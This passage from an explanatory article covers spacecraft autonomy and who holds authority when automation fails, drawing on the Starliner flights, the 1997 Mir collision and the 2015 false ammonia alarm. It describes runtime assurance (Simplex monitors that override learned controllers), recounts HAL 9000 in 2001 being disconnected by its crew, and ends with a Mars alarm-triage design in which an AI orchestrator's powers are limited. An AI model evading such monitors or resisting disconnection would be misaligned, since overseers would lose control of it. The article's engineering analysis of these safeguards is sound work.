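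Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) depicts this problem. A computer called HAL 9000 runs nearly everything on a ship bound for Jupiter. After HAL wrongly predicts that a part of the antenna will fail, the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting it. They can't cut the power, because HAL also keeps them alive. They would have to remove its reasoning functions while leaving the automatic ones running, and the surviving astronaut later does this by pulling out modules one at a time. This is possible only because HAL's designers kept the two kinds of function separate.

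### A simple controller under the complex one

Real spacecraft often have a similar separation. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a mission planner, human or automated, chooses the tasks. Lower layers turn each task into a route, then into a position or orientation to aim for, and finally into thrust or wheel speeds. If the planner stops, the lower layers can in principle keep holding the ship steady.

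Layers alone do not protect the ship from a planner or controller that keeps running but gives bad commands, so engineers use runtime assurance, which checks a controller's behaviour during operation and steps in when necessary. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, traces to work by Sha in 2001. It is attractive for machine learning because engineers usually cannot prove in advance that a large learned system will behave safely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason, as a complement to testing before use.

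*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A complex controller performs well but has no safety guarantee. A simple controller may be less efficient, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. A decision module monitors the system's state and the complex controller's proposed commands, and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

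The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before anything has gone wrong, while that controller can still keep the ship within its limits. Engineers call the set of states from which it can do so the recoverable region. The module has to check that the ship is in this region, as well as within its limits now, because switching may come too late once the ship has left it.

### An example with cabin temperature

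Suppose that a cabin must stay below 30°C. A learned controller saves power by predicting when the crew will exercise or sleep and adjusting the cooling to match. The simple controller just runs the cooling pump at full speed whenever the cabin is too warm. (The numbers here are invented.)

With no cooling and all the equipment running, the cabin warms by at most 0.2°C a minute. The decision module checks the temperature once a minute, and the pump takes 14 minutes to bring enough cold water round to stop the warming. So the cabin could warm for 15 minutes after the last good check, a rise of 3°C. The thermometer may also read half a degree too low. The highest reading at which the complex controller can stay in charge is therefore

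*T*switch = *T*max − *r*(*t*check + *t*start) − *e* = 30 − 0.2 × (1 + 14) − 0.5 = 26.5°C

where *r* is the fastest rate of warming, the two times are those for checking and for starting the cooling, and *e* is the thermometer's error. At a reading of 27°C the cabin is still comfortable, but the simple controller can no longer guarantee to keep it below 30°C. After a switch, the module should wait until the cabin has cooled to, say, 24°C before handing control back. Otherwise the two controllers could swap places every few minutes.

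The learned controller gets less freedom if the backup is slow. If the pump needed 30 minutes instead of 14, the switch would have to come at 23.3°C, an ordinary room temperature, so the simple controller would be in charge much of the time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, giving the decision module several verified controllers to choose from so that the complex one can operate safely in more situations.

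Another method uses a filter to correct the learned controller's command instead of replacing the controller. If the controller commands 10% cooling and the cabin needs at least 35% to stay recoverable, the filter raises the command to 35%. The 2021 tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes both methods. Filters interfere less, but Jäger and colleagues note that filters must solve an optimisation problem while the system is running and can make commands jump back and forth.

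The US Air Force has tried runtime assurance on simulated satellites steered by a neural network. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes how this safety layer enforced 14 constraints, including limits on motion, power and temperature. A human operator sets the limits and can override the network with scripted commands. Networks trained with the safety layer came to depend on it in risky states, unless the training penalised them each time it intervened. A neural controller from this line of work has since controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues say that early experiments favour this task because it is simpler to learn and safer to test than moving the spacecraft around.

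Simplex deals with one weakness of the station's three-lane computers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that identical copies can share a design fault, and that a backup that works differently is less likely to have the same one. But a different program would not have helped in 2007 if the same corroded line could have switched it off. On a Mars ship, the simple controller would need its own power supply and, ideally, its own sensors.

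### Diagnosis and planning have no simple backup

The cabin example works because one simple action, running the pump, is nearly always safe. But if the cabin is warming because of a blockage in the cooling loop, running the pump at full speed does nothing, and the calculation of 26.5°C is no longer valid because it depends on cold water arriving. Somebody has to find the blockage, and no simple, verified program can diagnose every fault that the complex program misdiagnoses.

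Doing nothing is not a safe default either. In the 2013 cooling failure, the pump was a risk whether it was on or off, and stopping the water to the Columbus heat exchanger made the problem worse. In 2007, a basic alarm could have shown that the computers had no power, but not that a connector behind a panel was wet.

Planning is also difficult because a plan can fail even when every step is safe. A Mars ship's software might keep the air clean each day by changing filters early, then run out of filters eight months from home. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the same problem in cars. Existing safety filters mostly deal with immediate dangers such as collisions, so its framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle with enough resources to finish its route.

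Such checks could help a crew, because checking a plan is usually easier than making one. *GURU* takes this approach, using a rules engine to decide between learned agents and established tools such as a validated solver. On a Mars ship, similar software could reject any plan that used too much power or too many filters. But it could apply only the limits that engineers had thought to write down, and after it rejected a bad plan, the crew would still need a good one.

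A ship could keep a cautious plan in reserve, such as switching off everything except air, cooling and communications. For diagnosis and planning, a simple backup like this can at most give the crew or Houston time to find the fault, and during a blackout the crew might need three weeks. People can act as the backup for some tasks, such as flying a capsule by hand, but four astronauts could not adjust the cooling by hand for months.

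### Gateway, a station that had to run itself

NASA planned for a similar length of time on Gateway, a small station near the Moon. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that four astronauts would have lived there for only a few months a year. When empty, Gateway had to be able to run for up to 21 days without contact with the ground, about as long as the longest blackouts expected on short-stay Mars missions. Each new crew would have taken over a station that software had been running.

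To prepare for missions like this, Frank's project at NASA built a program called a vehicle system manager and tested it on a simulated empty habitat. The test centred on a 55-minute eclipse, when the habitat's solar arrays would produce no power. The program monitored 208 readings and could respond to 159 faults. It scheduled 13 pieces of equipment in plans of 312 steps, and it could not leave certain systems off for more than 30 minutes.

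The design kept planning separate from execution. One program searched for a workable schedule and made a new one every five minutes, or sooner if a fault occurred. Another carried out the schedule and always gave the same result for the same sequence of inputs, which made it easier to verify. The design shows how a ship can use a complicated planner that often revises its schedule while keeping the part that sends commands simple, though it was not a full Simplex system.

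The evaluation covered only eight scenarios, all partly or wholly simulated. A fault model that the same project built for NASA's Orion capsule had about 5,000 faults, compared with 159 for the habitat. An empty habitat is also a less demanding test, because the software can switch off a lot of equipment without endangering anyone. With a crew aboard, it would have to keep the air breathable throughout.

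The handover to an arriving crew could be the hardest part. The software might have spent weeks working around a weak battery or a bad sensor, and the astronauts would need to know about every workaround before they altered anything. Until then, they would have authority over a station they did not fully understand, and switching off the software could undo a workaround that was keeping the station running.

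Gateway is unlikely to test this for NASA. In March 2026 the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said NASA was pausing Gateway "in its current form" to concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface, where it plans to reuse some of Gateway's equipment, according to Geo News' *NASA drops Moon Gateway plan* (2026). Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026) reported in June that the European Space Agency had decided to continue with the station. If NASA's crews leave the surface base empty between visits, the base will need much the same software, and each arriving crew will have to take over from that software.

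## Boeing's Starliner in 2019 and 2024: who flies when the automation fails

Flying a capsule is one of the few jobs on a spacecraft that a person can take over from software and do by hand. Boeing's Starliner, which is built to take astronauts to the space station, normally flies itself, but its automation had problems on two test flights. In December 2019 nobody was aboard to take over, and the capsule never reached the station. In June 2024 the software switched off five thrusters on the way to the station. One of the two astronauts aboard flew by hand for about an hour while controllers in Houston got most of the thrusters working again, and the capsule reached the station.

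### A wrong clock in 2019

Starliner launched without a crew on 20 December 2019, for a flight that should have lasted eight days. As planned, its Atlas V rocket released it on a path just short of orbit, so the capsule had to fire its own engines about half an hour after launch or fall back to Earth. The flight software timed that burn by a clock that counted from launch. Starliner should have set the clock from the rocket's computer late in the countdown, but it took the reading too early, so the clock was about 11 hours off.

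The rest of the software then worked as designed, but for the wrong part of the flight. The engines did not fire on time. The thrusters used up much of the propellant for the trip to the station by making constant small corrections, holding the capsule's angle more precisely than it yet needed. No part had failed, so software designed to detect failed parts would not catch the problem.

Controllers soon saw that the burn had not happened and sent commands to start it, but the first ones did not get through. NASA at first blamed a gap in coverage between relay satellites, and reviewers later found a noise problem on the radio link. By the time the capsule responded, it had enough propellant to reach a safe low orbit but not the station. It landed in New Mexico after two days. The flight missed its main goal because controllers lost contact for a few minutes, and a crew at Mars would wait longer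 than that for any answer from Earth.

On the day of the launch, NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said that a crew could have dealt with the problem. Mike Fincke and Nicole Mann, who were training to fly Starliner, said they could have given Houston more options. This is plausible, because astronauts would have known when they had launched without relying on the capsule's clock, and they could have stopped the unnecessary corrections and held the capsule steady by hand. But they would have had only about 15 minutes between leaving the rocket and the planned burn. Bridenstine, Fincke and Mann were also speaking before any investigation.

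A second error would have been much harder for a crew to catch. Before landing, the capsule drops its service module, the rear section that carries most of its thrusters. A mistake in the thruster settings could have sent the discarded module back into the capsule, and a crew would probably have noticed nothing wrong until the two separated. Engineers found the mistake during the flight, when the clock problem led them to recheck the software, and they transmitted a correction a few hours before landing.

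According to R&D World, NASA's safety panel warned in 2020 that the flight's faults could have destroyed the vehicle. The publication also reports a list of 80 corrective actions. NASA classed the problems as a "high visibility close call". An astronaut with a watch might have caught the first error, but engineers needed the code and time to read it to find the second.

### The approach of 6 June 2024

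Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, both former test pilots, launched aboard Starliner on 5 June 2024 and flew it by hand for about two hours that day. In Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), Wilmore recalled being tempted to rate its handling a one, the best mark on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale that test pilots use.

The service module has 28 small thrusters in four pods. Eight of them point backwards and push the capsule forwards. A thruster on one side also turns the capsule, so the flight computer needs another on the opposite side to cancel the turn. In *Starliner's flight to the space station was far wilder*, Wilmore told Berger that the left and right thrusters still balance if those at the top and bottom fail. But failures at the bottom and on the left leave the remaining push off-centre, so the capsule turns when the pilot wants to go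 straight.

Edwards (2024) logged the approach in US Eastern time in *Following thruster loss, Starliner arrives at the ISS* as NASA broadcast it. At 11:15 Starliner had lined up with the station, and controllers were already working on a thruster problem. At 11:25 the spacecraft was 260 metres away. Around this point, by Wilmore's account, the software switched off a second thruster. One more failure could put full control at risk, and he knew the flight rules required him to leave. Flight directors in Houston were already discussing whether to waive that requirement, but he did not know this.

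By 11:38 Wilmore was flying by hand, partly for a planned demonstration. The crew finished the demonstration early, at 11:47, but he kept flying because of the thruster trouble. A third thruster failed and then a fourth. The controls felt sluggish, and he could no longer move the capsule forward. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes NASA's investigation report, released in February 2026, which found that Starliner could not dock until some of the thrusters recovered.

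Leaving might have been no safer, because the capsule also needed thrusters to line up for the return to Earth. Wilmore thought they probably could not get home. The capsule was slightly below the station, where a craft orbits faster and so gradually drifts away. Williams was watching how far the capsule's nose had turned away from the station, because the software would have aborted the approach if its vision system had lost sight of the station.

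Controllers in Houston wanted to reset the thrusters, but Wilmore had to let go of the controls first. He waited until the capsule was steady and called "Hands off." The controllers then overrode the flight computer and fired the four thrusters it had switched off. Two worked again, but a fifth soon failed. Wilmore let go again for a second attempt, which recovered all but one thruster.

At 12:12 controllers were working to return Starliner to autopilot. It missed its 12:15 docking time, and at 12:19 it was moving back to 250 metres, outside the 200-metre safety zone around the station. At 12:45 it was approaching at 23 centimetres a second, and Houston had decided to keep the one bad thruster off. The software flew the rest of the way. At 13:03 the capsule was 50 metres out and moving at 5 centimetres a second, and at 13:16 it was holding 10 metres away to wait for better sunlight. Houston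 gave permission for the final approach at 13:31, and Starliner made contact three minutes later.

Reports differ on who did what during the resets. CBS News' *Boeing's Starliner successfully docks with space station after challenging rendezvous* (2024) describes controllers test-firing the thrusters one by one while Wilmore flew by hand throughout, although he remembers letting go of the controls. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boeing Starliner spacecraft docks at ISS with NASA astronauts after dramatic approach* says Williams test-fired four thrusters at NASA's request, and Edwards mentions a crew test. Most accounts give Houston the main role, but the crew may have been able to do some of the work from the cabin.

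### The software was right about the thrusters

After the docking, Boeing's programme manager, Mark Nappi, told reporters that the thrusters all appeared to be firing normally. He thought the software had probably rejected them because their performance did not exactly match its specifications.

NASA's investigators concluded that the thrusters really had been weak. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists the most probable causes as some of the liquid oxidiser (the chemical that burns the fuel) turning to vapour and Teflon parts in the valves bulging into the flow. According to New Space Economy's summary of the report, heat contributed to both. The software switched a thruster off when the pressure inside it dropped, because unburned propellant could otherwise build up and explode.

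Each shutdown was therefore reasonable, and may have helped by letting the thruster cool. But the software switched off the fourth thruster for the same reason as the first, although this left the capsule unable to move forward. The protective shutdown of the station's Russian computers in 2007 had a similar effect. In 2024 people had to weigh the danger of firing a weak thruster against the danger of being unable to dock, without knowing why the thrusters were weak.

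Controllers in Houston also had poor data. The computer could fire a thruster for as little as five thousandths of a second, but the capsule reported chamber pressure too infrequently for controllers to see many of these short pulses. After the two earlier uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, engineers had mistaken similar failures for faulty sensors. A diagnostic program with the same data could easily have made the same mistake. The investigators recommended recording the data more often, which would help both people and software.

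### Who was in charge at each step

Boeing had hired NASA's mission control to fly Starliner. Ed Van Cise was the capsule's flight director, and a separate flight director was responsible for the station. Accounts of the approach suggest the following division of duties.

| Step | Who monitored | Who controlled | Who had authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approach | Software, crew and Houston | Software | Houston's flight directors |
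| Thruster shutdowns | Software and Houston | Software | Software, under rules that engineers set before flight |
| Hand-flying near the station | Crew, Houston and the vision system | Wilmore, through the flight computer | Flight directors; software could also abort |
| Staying despite the flight rule | Crew and Houston | Wilmore | Flight directors |
| Thruster resets | Houston and crew | Mainly Houston, with Wilmore's hands off the controls | Houston chose to reset; Wilmore chose the moment |
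| Return to autopilot | Crew and Houston | Wilmore, then software | Houston asked and Wilmore agreed |
| Final approach and docking | Crew and Houston | Software | Houston gave permission |

The most dangerous overlap was in the authority to end the approach. Houston could order the capsule away, Wilmore could fly it away, and the software could abort by itself. Wilmore knew the written rule but did not know that Houston was about to waive it. If he had followed it at once, he would have flown away from the station with failing thrusters. The investigators judged that backing off for another attempt, or heading straight home, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk.

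The software and the controllers in Houston both monitored the thrusters and could assess them differently. Controllers could therefore correct a shutdown that made the larger situation worse, but they could also override a sensible one, and the data were too sparse for them to be sure which they were doing.

Wilmore and Houston also shared the decision to return to autopilot. In training, Wilmore had warned the flight directors that he might refuse to give up a working manual mode because he worried that he might not be able to get it back. He agreed because only one thruster was still off. If he had refused, Houston would have had the authority to insist but perhaps no quick way to make him comply.

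The investigators found that NASA's commercial crew programme, its station programme and Boeing still had overlapping roles after docking, and that it was unclear who would decide how the astronauts should return. Starliner flew home empty in September 2024, and Wilmore and Williams came back on a SpaceX capsule the following March. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) reports that NASA classed the flight as a "type A" mishap, its most serious category.

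NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed leadership and decision-making more than the hardware, but praised the crew and controllers for how they handled the approach. Starliner will next fly in January 2027, carrying only cargo, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) attributes the wait until 2028 for a crewed flight to further safety redesigns.

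### What NASA's rules require

NASA sets out what a spacecraft needs before it can carry people in its *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems*, a document numbered NPR 8705.2. Four of its requirements bear directly on manual control:

- The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft and its subsystems where this is necessary to carry out the mission, or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort.
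- The crew must be able to manually override higher-level software control and automation, such as an automatic abort, a configuration change or a mode change, when the transition to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event.
- The crew must be able to manually control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude, except during the atmospheric part of the ascent from Earth, when structural and thermal margins negate the benefits of manual control.
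- During manual control, the spacecraft must handle well enough for pilots to rate it one, two or three on the Cooper-Harper scale.

A catastrophic event is, broadly, one that could kill or permanently disable someone. The exception for overrides makes sense for a rocket climbing through the atmosphere, where a small steering error can break the vehicle apart. It is harder to apply when both choices are dangerous. Firing a thruster that the software had shut down carried some risk of explosion, but leaving it off could have stranded the crew. Designers have to decide before launch which overrides to allow, and they may not foresee a case like this.

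The same exception could cover much of a Mars ship. When the cabin's air depends on one program, the rule requires an override only if a backup controller can take over.

A spacecraft must also tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator without a catastrophic event, and it must be able to keep its crew alive without depending on communication with Earth. The second requirement still allows a crew to rely on Earth for other tasks. During Starliner's approach, the capsule could keep its crew alive without a radio link, but Houston led the work of recovering the thrusters.

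### Orion and the lunar landers

NASA's Orion capsule carried four astronauts around the Moon on the Artemis II mission in April 2026, and the crew flew it by hand near the rocket's spent upper stage. The pilots approached the stage and backed away from it, but they could not dock with it. NASA wanted to learn how Orion handles near another craft before a later crew has to dock with a lunar lander.

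Such a test is necessary, but it is weak evidence that manual control will work as a backup. Starliner passed a similar test almost perfectly on its first day, yet Wilmore could barely recognise it on the second. A crew is most likely to need manual control when something has broken, and the same fault may make the ship harder to fly. Simulators can cover many of these cases, but when Wilmore practised manual approaches with one of Houston's rendezvous specialists, they never tried losing four thrusters that pointed the same way.

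SpaceX and Blue Origin are each building a lunar lander, and they and NASA have yet to settle what manual control should be. NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audited both projects in March 2026 and reports that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's lander, a version of its Starship, meets the manual control requirement. ArcaMax quotes the audit as calling manual control "part of an essential crew survival strategy" and reports that Blue Origin had not decided on its controls. *NASA audit exposes gaps in Artemis lunar lander safety testing* (2026) reports that NASA's tracking showed the risk at SpaceX getting worse.

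A pilot of a modern spacecraft never controls it entirely by hand. When Wilmore moved his hand controller, a computer still chose which thrusters to fire. A lander might let the pilot steer all the way down, or only choose a new landing spot while software steers. If the steering software failed, only the first design would help, and it would still need a working computer to turn the pilot's movements into thrust. On all six Apollo landings, the commander took over the steering for the last part of the descent.

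According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*, the auditors also criticised NASA for not following the "test like you fly" principle in the landers' uncrewed demonstrations. No uncrewed landing can show how a pilot would cope. In February 2026, Isaacman added a test flight in Earth orbit before the first landing. That flight could give a crew practice in docking, but the first attempt to land one of these vehicles by hand might still come after its automation has failed above the Moon.

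### Hand-flying as a defence and as a danger

The 2024 approach is good evidence for keeping manual control. Wilmore held the capsule near the station long enough for Houston to work on the thrusters, and he felt through the controls that the ship's handling had changed. But he could not move the capsule forward without the thrusters it needed. After the repair, the software flew the docking. In 2022 the software had docked an uncrewed Starliner even after switching off some of the same rear-facing thrusters, though the failures on that flight were less severe.

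The investigators found that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the thruster shutdowns. It was a plausible cause, since the third and fourth thrusters failed after Wilmore took over and frequent firing heats them. The investigators did list the guidance system's demands on the thrusters as a factor, so gentler flying might have helped, whether the pilot or the software was in control.

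Manual control can create its own danger, as a collision at the Russian space station Mir showed. On 25 June 1997, the station's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship by remote control from inside Mir. The cargo ship was working, but Tsibliyev had taken the place of its automatic docking system as part of a test. Russia's space programme wanted to know whether crews could dock cargo ships this way, partly because the automatic system was expensive and came from Ukraine.

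Tsibliyev had a television picture from a camera on the Progress, but Mir was hard to make out against the clouds below. The radar that normally measured distance and speed was off, because engineers suspected it had interfered with the picture during an earlier attempt. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, were supposed to measure the distance through the windows with a hand-held instrument, but they could not find the Progress until it was very close. It was coming in too fast, and Tsibliyev fired its braking thrusters too late. The Progress struck a solar array and punctured the Spektr module.

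Air began to leak from the station. Lazutkin and Foale cut or disconnected the cables that ran through Spektr's hatch and sealed the module off. This saved the station, but it lost much of its electrical power. Russian officials at first blamed Tsibliyev. He was tired and had last practised in a simulator months earlier, but even a rested pilot with recent practice would have struggled to judge speed from a slowly growing image.

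Wilmore had much better information in 2024 than Tsibliyev had. Wilmore could feel the capsule respond, its vision system was tracking the station, and he was moving slowly. Tsibliyev was controlling a ship remotely, with no reliable measure of its distance or speed. A rule that gives the crew manual control will not protect them if the pilot lacks the information to use it safely. The pilot also needs recent practice, which is hard to get when software does nearly all the flying.

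### The same approach at Mars

A Mars crew could face a similar docking. In the reference mission described earlier, two of the four astronauts land on Mars and must later rejoin the ship that takes them home. Suppose their ascent capsule loses a fourth thruster near the ship, with Earth 20 light-minutes away. A reset command from Houston would arrive at least 40 minutes after the failure. If a fifth thruster failed just after the command arrived, the pilot would have to hold position for at least 80 minutes in total.

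Wilmore flew by hand for about an hour. He was grateful that two thrusters had started working again before the fifth failed, and said he had "no idea what would've happened" otherwise. At Mars, where Houston's commands would take 20 minutes to arrive, the fifth could fail before any thrusters were restored. The pilot would also have to let go of the controls for each reset at a moment Houston had chosen without knowing whether the capsule would be steady by then.

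The two astronauts aboard the ship could take over part of Houston's role, since they could communicate with the capsule without delay. They would need its thruster data, the ability to send it commands, and a procedure for test-firing each thruster safely. If Williams did run some of the tests from the cabin in 2024, this setup may not require much new equipment. Software could also work out which movements the remaining thrusters still allowed, which Wilmore did in his head while he flew.

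The decision to stay would be harder to replace. In 2024, flight directors who had spent years studying the capsule and the station waived a rule that required the crew to leave. A Mars crew would need the authority to waive such a rule and enough understanding of the ship to know when they should. Software could estimate the danger of staying and of leaving, but only from the available thruster data, and in 2024 the engineers had already drawn wrong conclusions from such data.

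## The false ammonia alarm of January 2015: who decides that an alarm is wrong

In 2024, Starliner's software switched off several weak thrusters, although engineers at first doubted that they were weak. On 14 January 2015, software on the space station raised an alarm for poisonous ammonia in the cabin when there was none. The six people aboard took shelter twice and spent most of the day behind a closed hatch, while controllers traced the alarm to a faulty data unit. Researchers at NASA and elsewhere have since used the event to design software that would help a crew on the way to Mars decide whether such an alarm is real.

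### Two retreats in one morning

Each of the station's water loops has an accumulator, a small tank that takes up changes in the volume of water. In ESA's *L-142* (2014), a log of her training, the Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti explained that if the accumulator's level rises, ammonia must be getting in through a heat exchanger, because nobody adds water to the loop.

On the morning of the alarm, the level in one of the Node 2 module's loops jumped by 15 percentage points to 55.62% (Ungar, Rankin and colleagues, *The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B*, 2015). Without needing anyone's approval, the software raised a toxic-atmosphere alarm, switched off the fans and closed the vents between modules to keep any gas from spreading. In 2009 the crew still had to press a button to stop the ventilation (Macatangay, *Ammonia Release on ISS*, 2009), but NASA had already asked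 for software to do it automatically.

The crew then acted from memory. In a log for ESA, Cristoforetti recalls that she smelled no ammonia but did not stop to sniff for it. She put on an oxygen mask and left with three crewmates for the Russian segment, which has no ammonia in its cooling system. The other two were already there, and the crew closed the hatch. The commander, Butch Wilmore, writes in NASA's book by flight directors that dust had set off several false fire alarms in the previous days, and that he had told the crew to treat the next alarm as real. When he saw the ammonia light, he first thought it couldn't be right, but then he shouted for masks.

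Controllers in Houston looked for other signs of a leak and found none. A few minutes after the alarm, they told the crew it was false, and the astronauts went back. They were putting the emergency equipment away when Houston ordered them out again because cabin pressure had risen slightly, as it would if gas were leaking in. This time the crew completed the procedure, changed into respirators with ammonia filters and used hand-held chemical tubes to confirm that the air in the Russian segment was clean.

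The flight director for the Columbus laboratory, writing for ESA, puts the alarm at 8:44 GMT, but NASA's report for the day gives 9:58, which may be the time of the second retreat.

### How Houston found the fault

Controllers had reason to take the rise in pressure seriously. In an April 2013 training simulation, transcribed in NASA's book, a computer failure hid the cooling loop's readings and the simulated crew then reported toxic gas. The life-support controller saw cabin pressure rising and correctly told the flight director that it was an ammonia leak. Harding (2015), who had the engineers' notes, reports in *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* that in 2015 the emergency response itself had raised the pressure. The engineers attributed the rise mainly to the stopped ventilation, though switching off equipment and using oxygen masks may have contributed.

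Controllers were also short of data. Two seconds after the alarm, three circuit cards failed in the data unit that relays Node 2's readings, cutting off the accumulator level reading that had triggered the alarm. The only instrument that could measure ammonia in the American segment's air was unplugged in the Japanese module, and the people who could have plugged it in were on the other side of the hatch.

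The first jump was the best clue that the alarm was false. Ammonia in the heat exchanger is at about ten times the pressure of the water. Ungar and colleagues explain that an instant jump would mean a large hole, which would have filled the accumulator completely. Macatangay estimates that a half-inch hole would fill it in three seconds and a pinhole in 38 seconds. The pressure in the water loop should also have jumped. Ungar and colleagues say it did not, although Harding reports a small rise.

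Controllers in Houston grew more confident over several hours that the alarm was false. At about noon GMT, they told the crew that a combination of sensor, computer and thermal problems might have looked like a leak, according to collectSPACE's *Ammonia leak alarm on space station has crew evacuate to Russian segment* (2015). An hour later they thought a false alarm even more likely, but doubted that the crew would return to the US segment that night. They had remotely restarted the water pump and switched the data unit off and on. After that, the accumulator reading was normal.

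At 20:05 GMT, about 11 hours after the first alarm, Wilmore and Terry Virts went in wearing respirators, tested the air and found no ammonia. The flight directors write that nobody had thought this failure of the data unit was credible, so no procedure covered it.

Houston first decided that the alarm was false, then that it might be real, and finally that it was false. The first decision was correct but rested on weak evidence. By Cristoforetti's account, the crew was still preparing to measure the air when Houston called them back. The final decision rested on a working accumulator reading, an explanation for the rise in pressure, and air samples that two people in respirators took inside the suspect modules.

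### Why a crew should obey an alarm that is probably false

Alarms on the station almost always come from false sensor readings, as Bergin noted in *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication* (2015). Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how this can happen even with a good detector. The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose that a real leak happens once in 50 years, that the software detects 99% of real leaks, and that it also raises one false alarm every two years. Then

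*P*(leak given alarm) = (0.02 × 0.99) / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.5) = 0.038, or about 4%

where 0.02 is the number of real leaks a year and 0.5 is the number of false alarms a year. Over a century, the crew would hear about 52 alarms, and two would be real.

Even if the software caught every leak, the chance that an alarm was real would still be about 4%, because real leaks are so rare. Reducing false alarms would raise that chance much more.

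| One false alarm every | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% |
| 2 years | 4% |
| 10 years | 17% |
| 50 years | 50% |

The same method shows why the rise in cabin pressure was misleading. Suppose that pressure rises in 90% of real leaks, and that controllers expect it to rise in only 5% of false alarms. A rise would then lift their estimate of the chance of a leak from 4% to 42%, and they would easily decide to order a second retreat. But if the emergency response raises the pressure in 90% of false alarms too, a rise is equally likely with or without a leak, and the chance stays at 4%.

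Even a 4% chance of a real leak can justify a retreat. If *p* is the chance that the leak is real, *M* is the harm from ignoring a real leak and *N* is the harm from a needless retreat, a crew should leave when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*. At 3.8%, the crew should leave if *M* is more than about 25 times *N*.

A missed leak could kill the whole crew. Macatangay estimated that a half-inch hole in a heat exchanger would bring the cabin to 700 parts per million of ammonia in about 11 seconds. The US workplace limit for immediate danger is 300. With a pinhole, the crew would have about 11 minutes. Nobody could analyse the data in 11 seconds, so the crew has to leave before anyone knows whether the alarm is real.

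The needless retreat of 2015 also took up most of a working day for six people, and shutting down one of the two ammonia loops halved the station's external cooling. Two days later, half the equipment in Node 2 and the Japanese and European laboratories was still off, according to NASA. The loop was not ready to restart until four days after the alarm. The timing was lucky, because the crew had been about to set up experiments with live fruit flies. The day before the alarm, Cristoforetti had finished another experiment that an evacuation would have ruined.

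Restarting the loop carried a small risk of causing a real leak. Some of the ammonia had cooled to about −30°C while it stood still, and pushing it into a heat exchanger could have frozen the water there, as could have happened in the Columbus heat exchanger in 2013. Ungar and colleagues describe two calculations of how cold one exchanger might get. One gave more than 15°C and the other less than 2°C. Both were above freezing, so engineers went ahead, adding the ammonia a few litres at a time.

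Six deaths would still be far worse than 25 weeks like that one, but the 4% figure does not justify every response. Stopping the fans does almost no harm and is easy to reverse. Shutting down a cooling loop means losing days. Releasing its ammonia into space would, in Cristoforetti's words, have crippled the station for a long time, and controllers held back from it. Each step needs stronger evidence than the one before, so it makes sense to let software stop the fans on its own and have people decide whether to release the ammonia.

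Both kinds of mistake could be worse on the way to Mars. A station crew that finds too much ammonia in the Russian segment can get into a Soyuz capsule and return to Earth. A Mars crew could not go home, and its ship might not have a second segment with separate cooling. Needless retreats would use up oxygen masks, which last about ten minutes each, and no cargo ship could bring more. A crew might also start to hesitate after repeated false alarms, and at these illustrative rates an astronaut would expect about 25 false alarms for each real one.

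### A design for the same alarm on the way to Mars

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) imagines the 2015 alarm happening on a ship bound for Mars. Conventional software still stops the ventilation, and the crew still leaves the module at once. New software, made up of several parts that each have limited powers, then helps the crew work out whether the leak is real.

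An AI agent called the orchestrator coordinates the others. It talks to the crew, proposes what to find out next and passes requests to the other programs. It can't rank the possible causes, change the official record, approve its own requests or steer the robot.

A separate program keeps the record of hypotheses. It lists the possible causes in order, with the uncertainty and evidence for each. Every piece of evidence carries its source, time, place and quality, and nobody can delete earlier entries. The record also distinguishes between measurements that were never taken, measurements that failed, and measurements that found nothing. All three came up in 2015. The air monitor was unplugged, the accumulator reading had dropped out, and the chemical tubes found no ammonia, though they covered only the Russian segment. In conversation, people could easily have described all three as "no sign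 of ammonia".

A small flying robot, already inside the closed module, collects evidence that the crew can't safely get. It receives a fixed task with a target, a list of measurements, stopping conditions and a time limit. In the replay, it carries a camera, a thermal imager and an ammonia sensor.

Before anything happens, the authority layer checks whether each request is in the right form, whether the program that sent it has permission, whether the request breaks any operating limit and whether a person has to confirm it.

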